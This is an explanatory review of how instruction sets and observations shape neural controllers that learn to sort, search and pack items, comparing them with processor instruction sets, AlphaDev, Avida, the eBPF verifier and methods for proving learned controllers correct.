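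### Beating the teacher within one interface

Reinforcement learning with a small imitation term beat the hand-written teacher in both interfaces, but the gains differed in kind. With neighbouring swaps, the learned policy used about one fewer instruction per item than insertion sort, saving 9 instructions on lists of 10, 96 on lists of 100 and 995 on lists of 1,000. Because the total number of instructions grows with the square of the list length, the saving fell from 17% on lists of 10 to 0.2% on lists of 1,000.

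With functions available, the learned policy's percentage saving over quicksort stayed roughly constant as lists grew. It used 7% fewer instructions on 1,000 items and 8% fewer on 100,000 (about 4.2 million against 4.6 million). It had trained on lists of 30 to 50 items. Shorter training lists would not have worked, because simple quadratic methods are faster on them.

Using fewer instructions did not save time, because the network has to run once for every instruction. The test on 100 lists of 100,000 items took three days, or about 43 minutes per list. The results come from the best models in a sweep over training settings, so they show what is possible with these interfaces rather than what training usually produces.

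### Searching and packing

Li and colleagues also trained controllers to find a number in an ordered list, with AssignMid available for binary search. The learned policies gave the right answer on every test list, but their speed did not carry over in the same way:

| List size | Binary search (hand-written) | Reinforcement learning plus imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
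| 200 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| 500 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 85.8 |

Doubling the list from 500 to 1,000 items adds fewer than three instructions to binary search, but doubles the number the learned policy uses. A policy that halved the range a few times and then moved to the target one item at a time would behave like this. It would be quick on short lists, and training did not penalise it for being slow on long ones. A controller can therefore be correct at every tested size and still be tuned to the sizes it trained on.

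In the knapsack problem, the score is the value of the best bag found before the budget runs out. Li and colleagues trained on four to eight items, then compared the learned policy with the depth-first teacher under two budgets, 20 and 100 instructions per item:

| Items | Teacher, 20 per item | Learned, 20 per item | Teacher, 100 per item | Learned, 100 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.82 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
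| 10 | 3.14 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.70 |
| 40 | 11.10 | 11.78 | 11.75 | 12.41 |
| 160 | 42.11 | 43.27 | 42.95 | 44.16 |
| 640 | 163.42 | 164.56 | 164.22 | 165.60 |

The learned policy did about as well as the teacher, or slightly better, with a fifth of the budget. On six items, the teacher's budget allows an almost complete search, so its score of 2.04 is close to the best possible. The learned policy came within 0.01 of that score in 120 instructions. In this task, reinforcement learning did better without a teacher than with one.

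The scores for 640 items are less impressive when compared with what the problem allows. Since the bag holds half the total weight, packing random items until it is full would score about 160. Packing the items with the most value per unit of weight would score about 260, but the policy can't use that method with the observation it receives. Here the interface lowers the score by far more than the learned policy improves on its teacher's.

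### What the sorting comparison leaves open

Several things changed between the experiment that failed at 40 items and the one that succeeded at 1,000, so comparing them can't show how much each change contributed. The observation shrank from every pair of items to a few local comparisons. The instructions went from naming any position to naming one of four indices, and those indices also gave the controller a little external memory. A feed-forward network also replaced the graph network. Li and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of how much the observation and instruction set matter.

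Long-distance swaps did not cause the first controller's failure, because the third interface includes a Swap that works over any distance and its controllers still sorted every test list. In both successful interfaces, the sets of possible observations and instructions are the same for 10 items as for 1,000. One way to isolate the effect of the observation would be to combine the whole-list view with the four-index instructions, which Li and colleagues did not report.

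The graph network may be part of the reason. Each node averages the messages from all the others. If one more item is smaller than a given item, that average might shift by 1/19 in a list of 20 but only 1/39 in a list of 40. Training on short lists never required the network to detect such small differences. If this was the problem, another way of combining messages might have helped without any change to the interface.

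The environment ends each sorting run, so "solved" means that the list reached the right order within the budget, not that the controller recognised this and stopped. Training never required the controller to choose an instruction for a fully sorted list, so the tests don't show what it would do if given such a list. Anyone who reused the controller would have to keep the environment's check for a sorted list. The search results don't depend on a check like this, because the controller ends those runs itself.

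### Smaller observations in other tasks

Several studies had reported that policies written as short programs coped better with unfamiliar problems than neural networks did. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a study that began as a 2025 workshop paper, traced much of this gap to differences in training. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

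Rajabpour and colleagues ran one of their tests on Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. In earlier work, the programs received only a few facts about the cells next to the robot, while some of the competing networks received the whole grid. The researchers gave a simple feed-forward network the same sparse observation as the programs, plus its own previous instruction. After training on small grids, the network worked on 100 × 100 grids and did better than the earlier programs. An agent that sees only nearby cells can get out of many mazes by keeping a wall on its right, and this rule doesn't depend on the size of the maze.

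This is better evidence about observations than the sorting comparison, because the robot's instructions stayed the same. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the observation, because the networks that received the whole grid also had a different architecture, a convolutional one meant for images. An LSTM with the local view also failed to scale, which suggests that a small observation is not enough if the network is hard to train.

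In a car-racing simulator, Rajabpour and colleagues changed only the reward, to favour more cautious driving. The policy trained with the new reward completed a track where the policy trained with the original reward crashed. Both policies used the same interface, so failure on new problems is not always due to the interface.

Another experiment used a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works and an agent needs to remember where it has been. Networks struggled, while an automated search for programs found breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outwards from the start. But the program also had a richer interface, because it was Python code that read the position of every wall and could build whatever data structures it needed. Its success is therefore as much evidence for the value of that interface as for the value of programs.

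In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that some available policy must work on the new problems (expressivity) and that training must be able to find it (discoverability). Li and colleagues' interface with functions made such a policy available for fast sorting, but reinforcement learning alone did not find it.

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) kept the games and their controls the same and trained the network to use less of each image. They trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and tested on 100 new ones. Scores on new levels improved greatly in a dodgeball game, where a player mostly needs to react to what is nearby, but only slightly in a maze game, where the right move can depend on almost the whole image.

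Horsch and colleagues point out that a learned filter also has to work on images it has never seen. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using ordinary code to select what the controller observes. The code makes the same comparisons correctly on a list of any length, but a person has to know beforehand which comparisons matter.

### Why a small observation might help

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical account. Their example is a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an endless grid. The agent observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"), not its position. It can sort its past observations and moves into eight abstract states, one for each direction of travel, and these same eight states are enough to reach the goal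 in close to the shortest time from any distance.

Without such merging, longer tasks would keep producing situations the agent never met in training. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on how much performance an agent loses on new tasks. One part of the bound covers errors from merging situations that need different actions, and the other covers errors from too little experience of each state. Merging more situations reduces the second kind of error but can increase the first.

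They take this to suggest that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. That seems too strong a claim about what a designer must build into the observation. To motivate abstraction, they allow the agent to do anything in situations it hasn't met, but trained networks usually extend what they have learned to new inputs in some regular way, sometimes correctly.

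In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers (the parts that select which inputs to use) to read a list of 16 different whole numbers and write them out in order. The networks could see the whole list at every step. All of them learned to sort lists of 16, but only some could sort longer ones, depending on their random starting weights.

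In one experiment with 100 starting points, 26% of the networks learned to rely on both attention layers, and these sorted longer lists almost perfectly. The rest relied on one layer and failed. Increasing the scale of the second layer's initial weights from 0.01 to 0.013 raised the share that relied on both layers from 26% to 100%. Increasing the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced that share to zero. The data, the observation and the possible outputs were the same throughout.

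Longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers contain more close neighbours, such as 41 and 42, and the one-layer method often confuses them. That confusion can't explain Li and colleagues' failure, because their environment supplied the result of every comparison. But Gatmiry and colleagues also found that the successful networks had learned to concentrate on fewer numbers at a time, a restriction that Li and colleagues' interface imposes by design. At the training length, each layer in the successful networks gave substantial weight to about 1.5 numbers on average, compared with 3.6 in the networks that failed.

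### A restricted interface can still fail

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes a network that sorts under restrictions much like those of Li and colleagues' second interface. Values can move only between neighbouring places, and the network receives the result of each comparison between neighbours. Each place in the list also has one of six labels, which mark the items being compared and how far the sort has got. After every step, the network must turn its internal numbers back into these labels, so small errors can't build up.

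After training on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128, but only with one extra training signal. Insertion sort moves each item left until it meets a smaller one, then switches to the next item. Positions further along the list need information about when this switch happens. A shared part of the network had access to every comparison and could send them that information. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't train that part directly to detect the switch, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16.

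In Li and colleagues' interface, a single controller makes all the decisions, and its observation already includes the comparison that ends an insertion. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's network had to learn to pick out that comparison from all those in the list and send it where it was needed. This made training much harder, even though both designs use local comparisons and neighbouring swaps.

A standard network, in which every item can exchange messages with every other, was trained on each step of insertion sort but mostly didn't follow those steps. After four steps, its internal state already contained the sorted order for 32 of 64 test lists, while insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on all of them. Training a network on a method's intermediate steps therefore doesn't ensure that it follows the method.

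### The same tool with different networks

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that used the same external tools, including Mamba, which has a fixed-size memory, and Pythia, a transformer whose memory grows with the text it reads. Mamba, using a pointer-based memory tool, learned addition from sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers.

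The networks also learned to fix bugs in codebases of up to 16 files by imitating example runs. Pythia did better on small codebases. Mamba did better on codebases larger than those in training, but only when the examples showed an agent repeatedly running and editing the code.

Malach and colleagues also prove a limit on what such a model can do with one tool call. A memory of k bits has only 2ᵏ possible states. Once the tool has replied, everything the model writes depends on that state, so a model that makes no random choices can give at most 2ᵏ different answers. The sum of two n-digit numbers can take about 2 × 10ⁿ values, which exceeds any fixed 2ᵏ when n is large enough. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help, because the model must still carry all information forward in the same k bits.

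If the model can call the tool repeatedly, it can store intermediate results outside its own memory and the limit no longer applies. Malach and colleagues prove that, for any computable task of this kind, a simple learning method trained on suitable example runs can reach a low error rate at every length.

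## How do these interfaces compare with processor instruction sets?

Li and colleagues modeled their interfaces on ordinary processors. A processor's instruction set is the list of basic operations the chip can carry out, and people design it, as they do a controller's. Processor designers want to run any program quickly, whereas Li and colleagues wanted a short list of operations from which a network could learn methods that work on inputs of any length. Designers of restricted virtual machines, which are processors that exist only in software, give up some generality so that a checking program can approve code before it runs.

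### From MoveVar to INC

Li and colleagues point out that MoveVar and AssignVar have direct counterparts in x86, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors, and their function calls also resemble x86's.

| Controller's instruction | x86 counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MoveVar(i, ±1) | INC, DEC | MoveVar stops at the ends of the list, while INC wraps round to zero after the largest number |
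| AssignVar(i, j) | MOV | MOV can also read and write memory |
| FunctionCall | CALL | CALL saves only the place to return to, while FunctionCall also saves the variables and passes arguments |
| Return | RET | RET only jumps back, while Return also restores the variables and delivers a result |

The last two rows matter for safety. On x86, the saved return address traditionally sits in ordinary memory, where a faulty program can overwrite it. RET then jumps to whatever address is stored there, and attackers have used this for decades to take over programs. Li and colleagues' controller has no instruction that edits a saved entry on the call stack, so a function can return only to the point where it was called.

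A processor also has three abilities that these interfaces lack:

- **Arbitrary addresses.** A processor can calculate an address and read or write whatever is stored there, as far as the operating system permits. The sorting controller can reach only the items at or next to its four indices. Li and colleagues criticise older tape-based designs because a head that moves one cell at a time is slow to reach a distant cell. Their own sorting interfaces share some of this weakness, since AssignVar can send an index only to a place where another index already is.
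- **Arithmetic.** The sorting controller can add or subtract one from an index, and the search controller can also find a midpoint. Neither can add two items of the list together.
- **Jumps of its own making.** A processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register, and a program can calculate a new address and jump there. The controller has no such register. The function number and previous instruction in its observation are only a rough guide to where it is.

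The controller has one advantage over a processor, which is that each sorting observation contains the results of 20 comparisons. A processor would need at least one instruction for each. Li and colleagues report that a learned policy uses fewer instructions than quicksort, but they compare it with quicksort written for the same interface, and these instruction counts have no simple relation to x86 instruction counts.

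The network is also slow. In the test on lists of 100,000 items, it issued roughly 1,600 instructions a second, while one core of a modern processor carries out billions a second. Each observation in the quicksort interface has 129 numbers, and the network needs about 16,000 multiplications to process them before it starts choosing an instruction. Li and colleagues hoped that future processors would include "Neural Logic Units" to run such networks quickly.

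### Writing a program instead of acting at every step

The other way to avoid this overhead is to use the network only once, to write a program. Three of the four researchers behind the sorting experiments later worked on AlphaDev, which did this with real x86 instructions. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a single-player game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the environment runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs, and AlphaDev observes the program so far and the resulting contents of registers and memory.

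AlphaDev chooses each instruction by searching a tree of possible continuations, guided by a network that estimates which instructions are promising and how well the program will turn out. The reward depends on how correct the outputs are and on the program's length or measured speed. When the task is to sort three items, the tests cover every possible input order, and the environment compares each output with the correctly sorted list.

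Mankowitz and colleagues also removed some instructions from the game to shrink the search. For example, a program could read and write each memory location only once, had to use registers in a fixed order and could not make two comparisons in a row. Even for the hardest sorting task, AlphaDev explored only 12 million programs, while a random search over the same instructions explored as many as 31 trillion.

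| Task | AlphaDev's program (instructions) | Best human program (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

For three items, the human program works out the smallest of A, B and C near its end. An earlier step has already put B and C in order, so comparing A with B is enough, and AlphaDev's program leaves out the unnecessary instruction.

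Shorter programs are not always faster, especially when they contain branches. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded measured speed instead of length, AlphaDev's program for up to five items took about 6% less time than the human one, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the table. They translated the programs for exactly three, four and five items into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library adopted them. The gain was up to 70% on lists of five and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000, where the small sorts are only part of a larger method.

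Millions of people now use the sorting code AlphaDev produced without running its network. A programmer can read and test the code, and its behaviour will stay the same until someone edits it. Li and colleagues' controller, by contrast, has to run its network at every step of every sort, and the method it follows exists only in the network's weights.

In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction between networks that write explicit programs and networks that emit machine instructions as they read the input. Their own network writes programs in BF, a Turing-complete language with eight instructions. It receives a reward only after the finished program has run on test cases. When they added a bonus for brevity, the network produced short programs that people could read.

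Abolafia and colleagues also changed the BF language to make learning easier. BF's only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket. A human programmer would usually want an error message for one, but their interpreter ignored it, so every string of characters counted as a valid program.

Writing a program in advance also has drawbacks. AlphaDev's largest sorting programs handle eight items, whereas Li and colleagues' controller sorted 100,000. A fixed program can respond only to conditions that its instructions test for. If the right action depends on something hard to put into rules, such as what a camera image shows, the program still has to call a network.

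### "Shortest" depends on the list

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof, by exhaustive search of about 10³² programs, that no program of fewer than 17 instructions sorts three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs. The first has 14 instructions and contains a loop. It also compares a register directly with a memory location and later reads that location again, both of which AlphaDev's rules excluded. The second has 15 instructions and no loop or branch. It uses two arithmetic instructions to combine the comparison results into a single number, then looks up each item's position in a small table.

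The exhaustive search covered only one restricted list of instructions and one set of rules for using them, so the claim was too broad for x86 as a whole. Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In Neri's benchmarks, AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) list their four instructions exactly: copy one register to another, compare two registers, copy only if the last comparison was "less", and copy only if it was "greater". Their programs start with the items already in registers. Using these instructions, a systematic search on an ordinary notebook computer, without a neural network, found sorting programs in about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev took. The search also proved that sorting four items takes at least 20 instructions. Adding four to load the items and four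 to store them gives 28, the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human one, so neither can be shortened using these instructions.

The short list of instructions also makes testing much more powerful. None of the four instructions contains a constant, so a program can respond only to how the numbers compare with one another, not to their specific values. Ullrich and Hack conclude that a program that sorts every ordering of 1, 2 and 3 will sort any three numbers, so six tests would cover an infinite set of inputs.

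That is nearly right, but it overlooks ties. Take this program for two items, in which s is a spare register that starts at 0 and each copy goes from the second register to the first:

```
compare       r1, r2
copy if less     s, r1
copy if greater  s, r2
copy if greater  r2, r1
copy          r1, s
```

It sorts both 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly. When the input is 5, 5, neither condition holds, so nothing is written to s and the output is 0, 5. A complete test must therefore include equal items, which raises the number of patterns for three items from 6 to 13. Neri's speed benchmark uses all 13. Because the instruction set is so limited, a short list of tests can still prove that a program is right for every input.

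### Program search in 2026

Language models now do much of the work that AlphaDev's network did. Typically, a model proposes a whole program, ordinary software compiles, tests and times it, and the results go back to the model for another attempt. Developers widely use this approach for programs that run on graphics processors, where speed depends on hardware details that few engineers know well.

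*SuperCoder* (2025) tested 23 language models on speeding up x86 code that a standard compiler had already optimised as far as it could. The best model, Claude Opus 4, produced code that passed the tests in 51.5% of cases, with an average speedup of 1.43 times over the compiler's code. Much stronger models have come out since. These programs take their inputs from outside and may contain constants, so passing the tests doesn't prove that the new code always does the same as the old.

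Search without a neural network is still competitive for short pieces of code, and its results can be proved correct. *EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries replacements for short sequences of instructions, starting with the shortest. It first runs each candidate on test cases. A logic solver then either proves that the candidate matches the original on every input or finds an input where they differ, which becomes a new test case. The system collected 795 replacement rules, which made programs 24% smaller on average.

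### What evolved on different virtual processors

AlphaDev searched for programs in an existing instruction set, while *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) varied the instruction set itself. The study used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, with random mutations, and compete for space. A program that performs a useful task, such as a logical operation on its inputs, gets a faster virtual processor, so it can copy itself more often.

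The standard Avida processor has 26 instructions, three registers and two small stacks. Bryson and Ofria tested 25 modified designs on seven sets of tasks. For each combination of design and task set, they ran 200 populations of 3,600 programs, which evolved for about 12,000 generations on average. They changed one kind of feature at a time, kept a version that had done well, and built the next change on it.

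The table gives the median share of tasks that the evolved programs performed before and after each change. One set of tasks had 77 logical operations, and the other rewarded the first 32 Fibonacci numbers.

| Change to the processor | Logic tasks | Fibonacci numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Several arguments per instruction | 0.18 → 0.51 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| 16 registers instead of 3 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.27 |
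| Explicit labels as the only targets for jumps | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| Separate instructions for input and output | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.38 → 0.45 |
| Conditional jumps | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
| Standard design against one with all six kinds of change | 0.19 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.46 |

The largest gain came from letting programs specify arguments more precisely. On the standard processor, a program could change which registers an addition used only by shifting them all together. The modified processor let it choose both inputs and the destination separately. The share of logic tasks performed almost tripled, even though the change added no new operations.

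Adding registers had a surprisingly small effect. Sixteen registers required 13 extra instructions, which lengthened the standard list by half, but neither result for sixteen registers was a statistically significant change. The extra instructions did hurt in a task that rewarded programs for producing particular numbers, where success roughly halved with eight or more registers.

Conditional jumps helped programs follow a marked path, where the next move depends on the sign just read, though success reached only about 1%. The same jumps lowered the programs' overall fitness on the logic tasks, which need little branching.

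The standard processor is Turing-complete in design, so the tasks were possible without these changes, but the changes affected how easily evolution found solutions. A task can be possible and still be very hard to evolve. For example, Bryson and Ofria had a hand-written program that sorted ten numbers on the standard processor, using almost every place on both stacks, but evolution rarely made progress on sorting under any design.

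Splitting the combined input and output instruction in two reduced sorting success from almost nothing to zero, probably because it made echoing the list harder. The combined instruction output one number and read the next, so a program that repeated it would echo the list. Random lists are sometimes partly in order, and echoing such a list earned a reward. With two separate instructions, echoing took two coordinated mutations and twice as many steps. Some of the earlier sorting success was therefore probably due to lucky input rather than sorting.

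These results come from mutation and selection, and might not apply to networks trained by gradient descent. They are consistent with Li and colleagues' experience that a search can fail to find a good method even when the instruction set allows it. Bryson and Ofria's work also shows that the size of an instruction set is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn.

### Instruction sets restricted for checking

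The designers of the eBPF virtual machine put checking first. eBPF lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic or watching for attacks. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer or expose all its memory, so each program must pass a checker called the verifier before it runs there. According to Zhu and colleagues, the main requirements are that the program is certain to finish, stays below a size limit and accesses memory only in safe ways.

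The verifier works in two steps, as the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page explains. It first examines the possible routes through the program and rejects the program if it contains a loop or an instruction that can never be reached. Without loops, no instruction can run twice on the same route, so a program with 1,000 instructions stops within 1,000 steps. (Newer kernels also accept loops if the verifier can establish that they end.)

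In the second step, the verifier simulates every possible route from the first instruction, tracking what kind of value each register holds. At the start, register R1 holds a pointer, the address of the data the program may examine. If the program copies R1 to R2, the verifier marks R2 as a pointer too. If the program instead sets R2 to R1 + R1, the verifier marks R2 as a plain number, because the sum of two addresses is not a meaningful address. If the program later tries to read memory through that R2, the verifier rejects the program before it ever runs.

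Checking every route through a program can take a long time, since twenty yes-or-no branches in a row allow about a million routes. The verifier therefore skips situations it has already covered and rejects programs that would take too long to check. It also rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove they are safe. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since no checker can correctly decide whether a program is safe for all programs in a general-purpose language.

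The restrictions also apply to automated search. Zhu and colleagues found that many rewrites that leave a program's results unchanged would fail the verifier, so their system checks each candidate against the safety rules before trying to prove it equivalent to the original. A language model or any other program writer could work the same way, proposing any program while the kernel runs only those that pass the verifier.

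Li and colleagues' interfaces provide safety differently, by building limits into each instruction. MoveVar, for example, stops at the end of the list, but the interfaces don't restrict the sequence of instructions. This design suits a controller whose next instruction isn't known in advance. It also allows a run to continue forever, so their environments need a limit on the number of steps.

The verifier also does not check a program's purpose. A program that discards every incoming packet can finish promptly, obey every memory rule and still cut the computer off from the network.

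### The rule of least power

The web's designers made a general rule about a similar trade-off. *The Principle of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, recommends choosing the least powerful language that suits a given purpose. The consortium's architecture group approved the final version in March 2006 as "The Rule of Least Power" (Quint, 2006).

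The aim was to make information easier to reuse. Other programs can sort a shop's prices, search them or compare them with another shop's if the shop publishes them as a plain table. If it instead publishes a script that draws the prices on the screen, other programs have to run the script to find out what it displays, because there is no general way to predict that from the code alone.

Some people have since stretched the rule to cover all system design. Kevin Braun objected to this in a mailing list message, which Mendelsohn (2012) quotes in a reply. Braun pointed out that the rule is about languages for the web and argued that it was not meant as a broad principle of architecture.

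The reasoning also applies to controllers, but "least powerful" has to refer to what the instructions can change and store, not how many there are, because even a one-instruction computer can be Turing-complete. By that measure, the knapsack interface follows the rule closely, since its instructions can change only the bag, the index and the record of unfinished calls.

### A universal instruction set for controllers

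Li and colleagues consider it a limitation that a person must design a new interface for each task. One remedy they propose is a "universal" instruction set that would cover many tasks, as a processor's does.

They want to save considerable work. They designed their interfaces by first writing a known algorithm, such as quicksort, as a scripted controller. This showed which instructions and observations the algorithm needed. A designer has no such starting point for a task without a known algorithm.

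The search task already reuses the comparison features and two instructions from sorting, MoveVar and AssignVar, and adds three new instructions. Function calls work the same way in sorting and in the knapsack problem. If tasks shared one instruction set, engineers would write and test the code behind each instruction only once. A network trained on one task might also learn the next one faster, though Li and colleagues did not test whether it would.

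The longer list of instructions might not hinder learning much. Programs in Avida mostly did well when the instruction set included instructions they had no use for, although Bryson and Ofria did not test whether the evolved programs worked on inputs longer than those they had evolved with.

The greater loss would be the list's restrictions on what the controller can do. An instruction set that covers many tasks would almost certainly include a general instruction for writing to memory, and a knapsack controller could use it to change the weight limit or to treat the memory as a tape.

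Processor designers solved the same problem outside the instruction set. Every program on a computer uses the same general instructions, but the operating system decides which parts of memory each program may access, and the processor blocks certain instructions unless the operating system is running. Controller designers could likewise share a large catalogue of instructions and enable only the few each task needs. They would keep most of the reuse, and a reviewer would still have only a short list to examine.

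With a shared catalogue, designers would still have to choose the observations, which are harder to share. The sorting controller needs an observation that shows which of two items is larger, while the knapsack controller needs one that shows whether the remaining items would fit in the bag. Every controller could take the whole memory as input, whatever its task, but Li and colleagues' first sorting network, which took the whole list as input, failed on lists of 40.

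## Can a learned controller be proved correct?

Li and colleagues tested their later sorting controllers on 100 lists of each size and found no failures. A proof would cover every list, not just the ones tested. If a controller has no memory and only finitely many possible observations, we can prove it correct directly by running the network on every observation and checking that its choice matches that of an algorithm known to be correct.

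### Checking every observation

The proof goes through a run step by step. The network and the known algorithm, or teacher, start from the same state of the environment, so they receive the same observation. If they choose the same instruction, the environment moves to the same next state, and they again receive the same observation. A network that agrees with the teacher on every observation therefore repeats the teacher's runs exactly, on inputs of any length, and is correct if the teacher is.

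Such a policy is a table. The knapsack table has at most 2,016 rows, so a computer can check it in under a second, and rows that can never come up don't need to match. Even the 370 million possible observations of the neighbouring-swap interface can all be checked. Each one takes the network a little over 10,000 multiplications, and a modern graphics processor can do the total of several trillion in a few seconds.

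The controller must always issue its most probable instruction. If it sampled instead, and gave the teacher's instruction a probability of 99.9999% at every step, it would have only a 37% chance of matching the teacher throughout a run of a million steps.

This method fails when the controller has its own memory, because its choice can then depend on everything it has observed. Longer inputs produce longer histories, so the number of possible histories is unlimited.

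### Using recursion to make the check finite

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, got around this for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter of Reed and de Freitas. That network has a memory, which starts blank each time the network enters a subprogram. The original addition program is a loop that adds one column of digits and then moves left, so on a 5,000-digit sum the network carries its memory through 5,000 rounds.

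Cai and colleagues changed only the training traces. In their version, the program adds one column, moves left and calls itself to add the remaining columns. Each call starts with a blank memory and lasts for a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within it.

To prove such a program correct, one has to check its base cases, where it should stop, and its reduction steps, where it should do one piece of the work and hand on a smaller problem. If V is the set of all observation sequences that can occur within one call, M the network and P the correct program, the condition is

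M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

Cai and colleagues built V from the observations possible when the main program starts. They worked out how each step of the correct program changes these observations, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. Then they chose a set of problems that together produce every sequence in V, and ran the network on those problems.

| Task | Training traces | Problems needed for the proof | Largest size tested | Looping version at that size |
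|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 20,181 | 5,000 digits | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 3, up to 7 items | 1 list of 10 | 70 items | 0% |
| Topological sort | 6, up to 7 points | 73 graphs | 120 points | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, of 5 items | 1 list of 10 | 70 items | 0% |

(A topological sort orders the points of a graph so that each arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one, as in a list of tasks where some must be done before others.) The recursive networks solved every test problem. The looping network did just as well on addition, but it carries its memory through the whole sum, so Cai and colleagues could prove nothing about sums longer than those they had tried.

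Small changes to the interface made proofs much easier or harder. In bubble sort, the network originally observed the two digits under its pointers. Cai and colleagues replaced them with the result of comparing the two, because the digits made V needlessly large. In quicksort, the network observes only four yes-or-no facts, so a single list, 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7, produces every sequence in V. An earlier quicksort interface had no instruction for setting one pointer directly to the position of another. It worked equally well in tests, but the extra steps it needed complicated the proof so much that Cai and colleagues dropped that interface.

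A person still has to get V right, because the proof is incomplete if V is missing a sequence. V also has to be small. Cai and colleagues note that the method would not work for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, which have too many possible observations to list.

A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so it can stop holding once the network is trained on another task. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) reports that a recursive network that had learned one set of programs perfectly was at most 12.9% accurate on them after learning another set.

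One approach is to teach the network only four general patterns: do things in sequence, choose between two options, repeat along a list, and split a problem into several parts. This core is checked once, using 11 short traces, and its weights are then frozen. A new task needs only a new program built from the four patterns, plus small networks that detect conditions such as "the pointer is at the end". For bubble sort, checking these detectors takes 123 test inputs, compared with 2,078 for an earlier method.

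Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, applied the same kind of enumeration to graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths. In their network, each point and connection in the graph has one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a point receives exactly one message, from itself or one neighbour, and its next state depends only on that message and its current state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could therefore check every combination of message and state against the textbook algorithm. Distances and other numbers are kept separate from the states. They are used only to break ties over which message a point receives, and the network can change them only through fixed operations, such as adding one.

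After training on graphs of up to 16 points, the networks solved every test graph on six problems, including graphs of 1,600 points, and the enumeration extends this result to graphs of any size. The textbook algorithm still determined how many steps each run took. The networks also needed its intermediate steps as training data. Without them, no network scored perfectly on even the simplest problem, breadth-first search. The best of these networks mostly used their states to record each point's distance from the start, and made errors once the distance exceeded the number of states.

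### Learning from traces with hidden states

Papazov and colleagues went further and proved results about a controller that keeps its memory for a whole run, the one that works on an unlimited grid one cell at a time. Its memory is a short list of numbers, h. For each symbol x that it might read, training sets three grids of weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. At each step the controller computes

new memory = A[x]h, scores for writing = B[x]h, scores for moving = C[x]h

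and takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores. To keep track of whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s, for example, h could be (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd. A[1] would then swap the two numbers, and A[0] would leave them as they are.

Each training trace records what the hand-written expert read, what it wrote and how it moved, but not its internal state, so the controller has to learn what to remember. Cai and colleagues' traces contained more information, because they marked every call and return.

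Traces still carry far more information than inputs and outputs. Papazov and colleagues cite E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Two of them had earlier proved that traces remove this limit in principle, though no method can learn every such controller from a reasonable amount of data.

The expert for addition works digit by digit, as a person would on a blackboard. It takes the last digit of the second number, moves it left along the row below to a marker, adds it to the digit above the marker and deals with any carry. Then it moves the marker one place left and fetches the next digit. A similar expert does multiplication, and another runs programs written on the grid.

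| Task | Training traces | Longest training input | Weights | Longest test passed | Training runs that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
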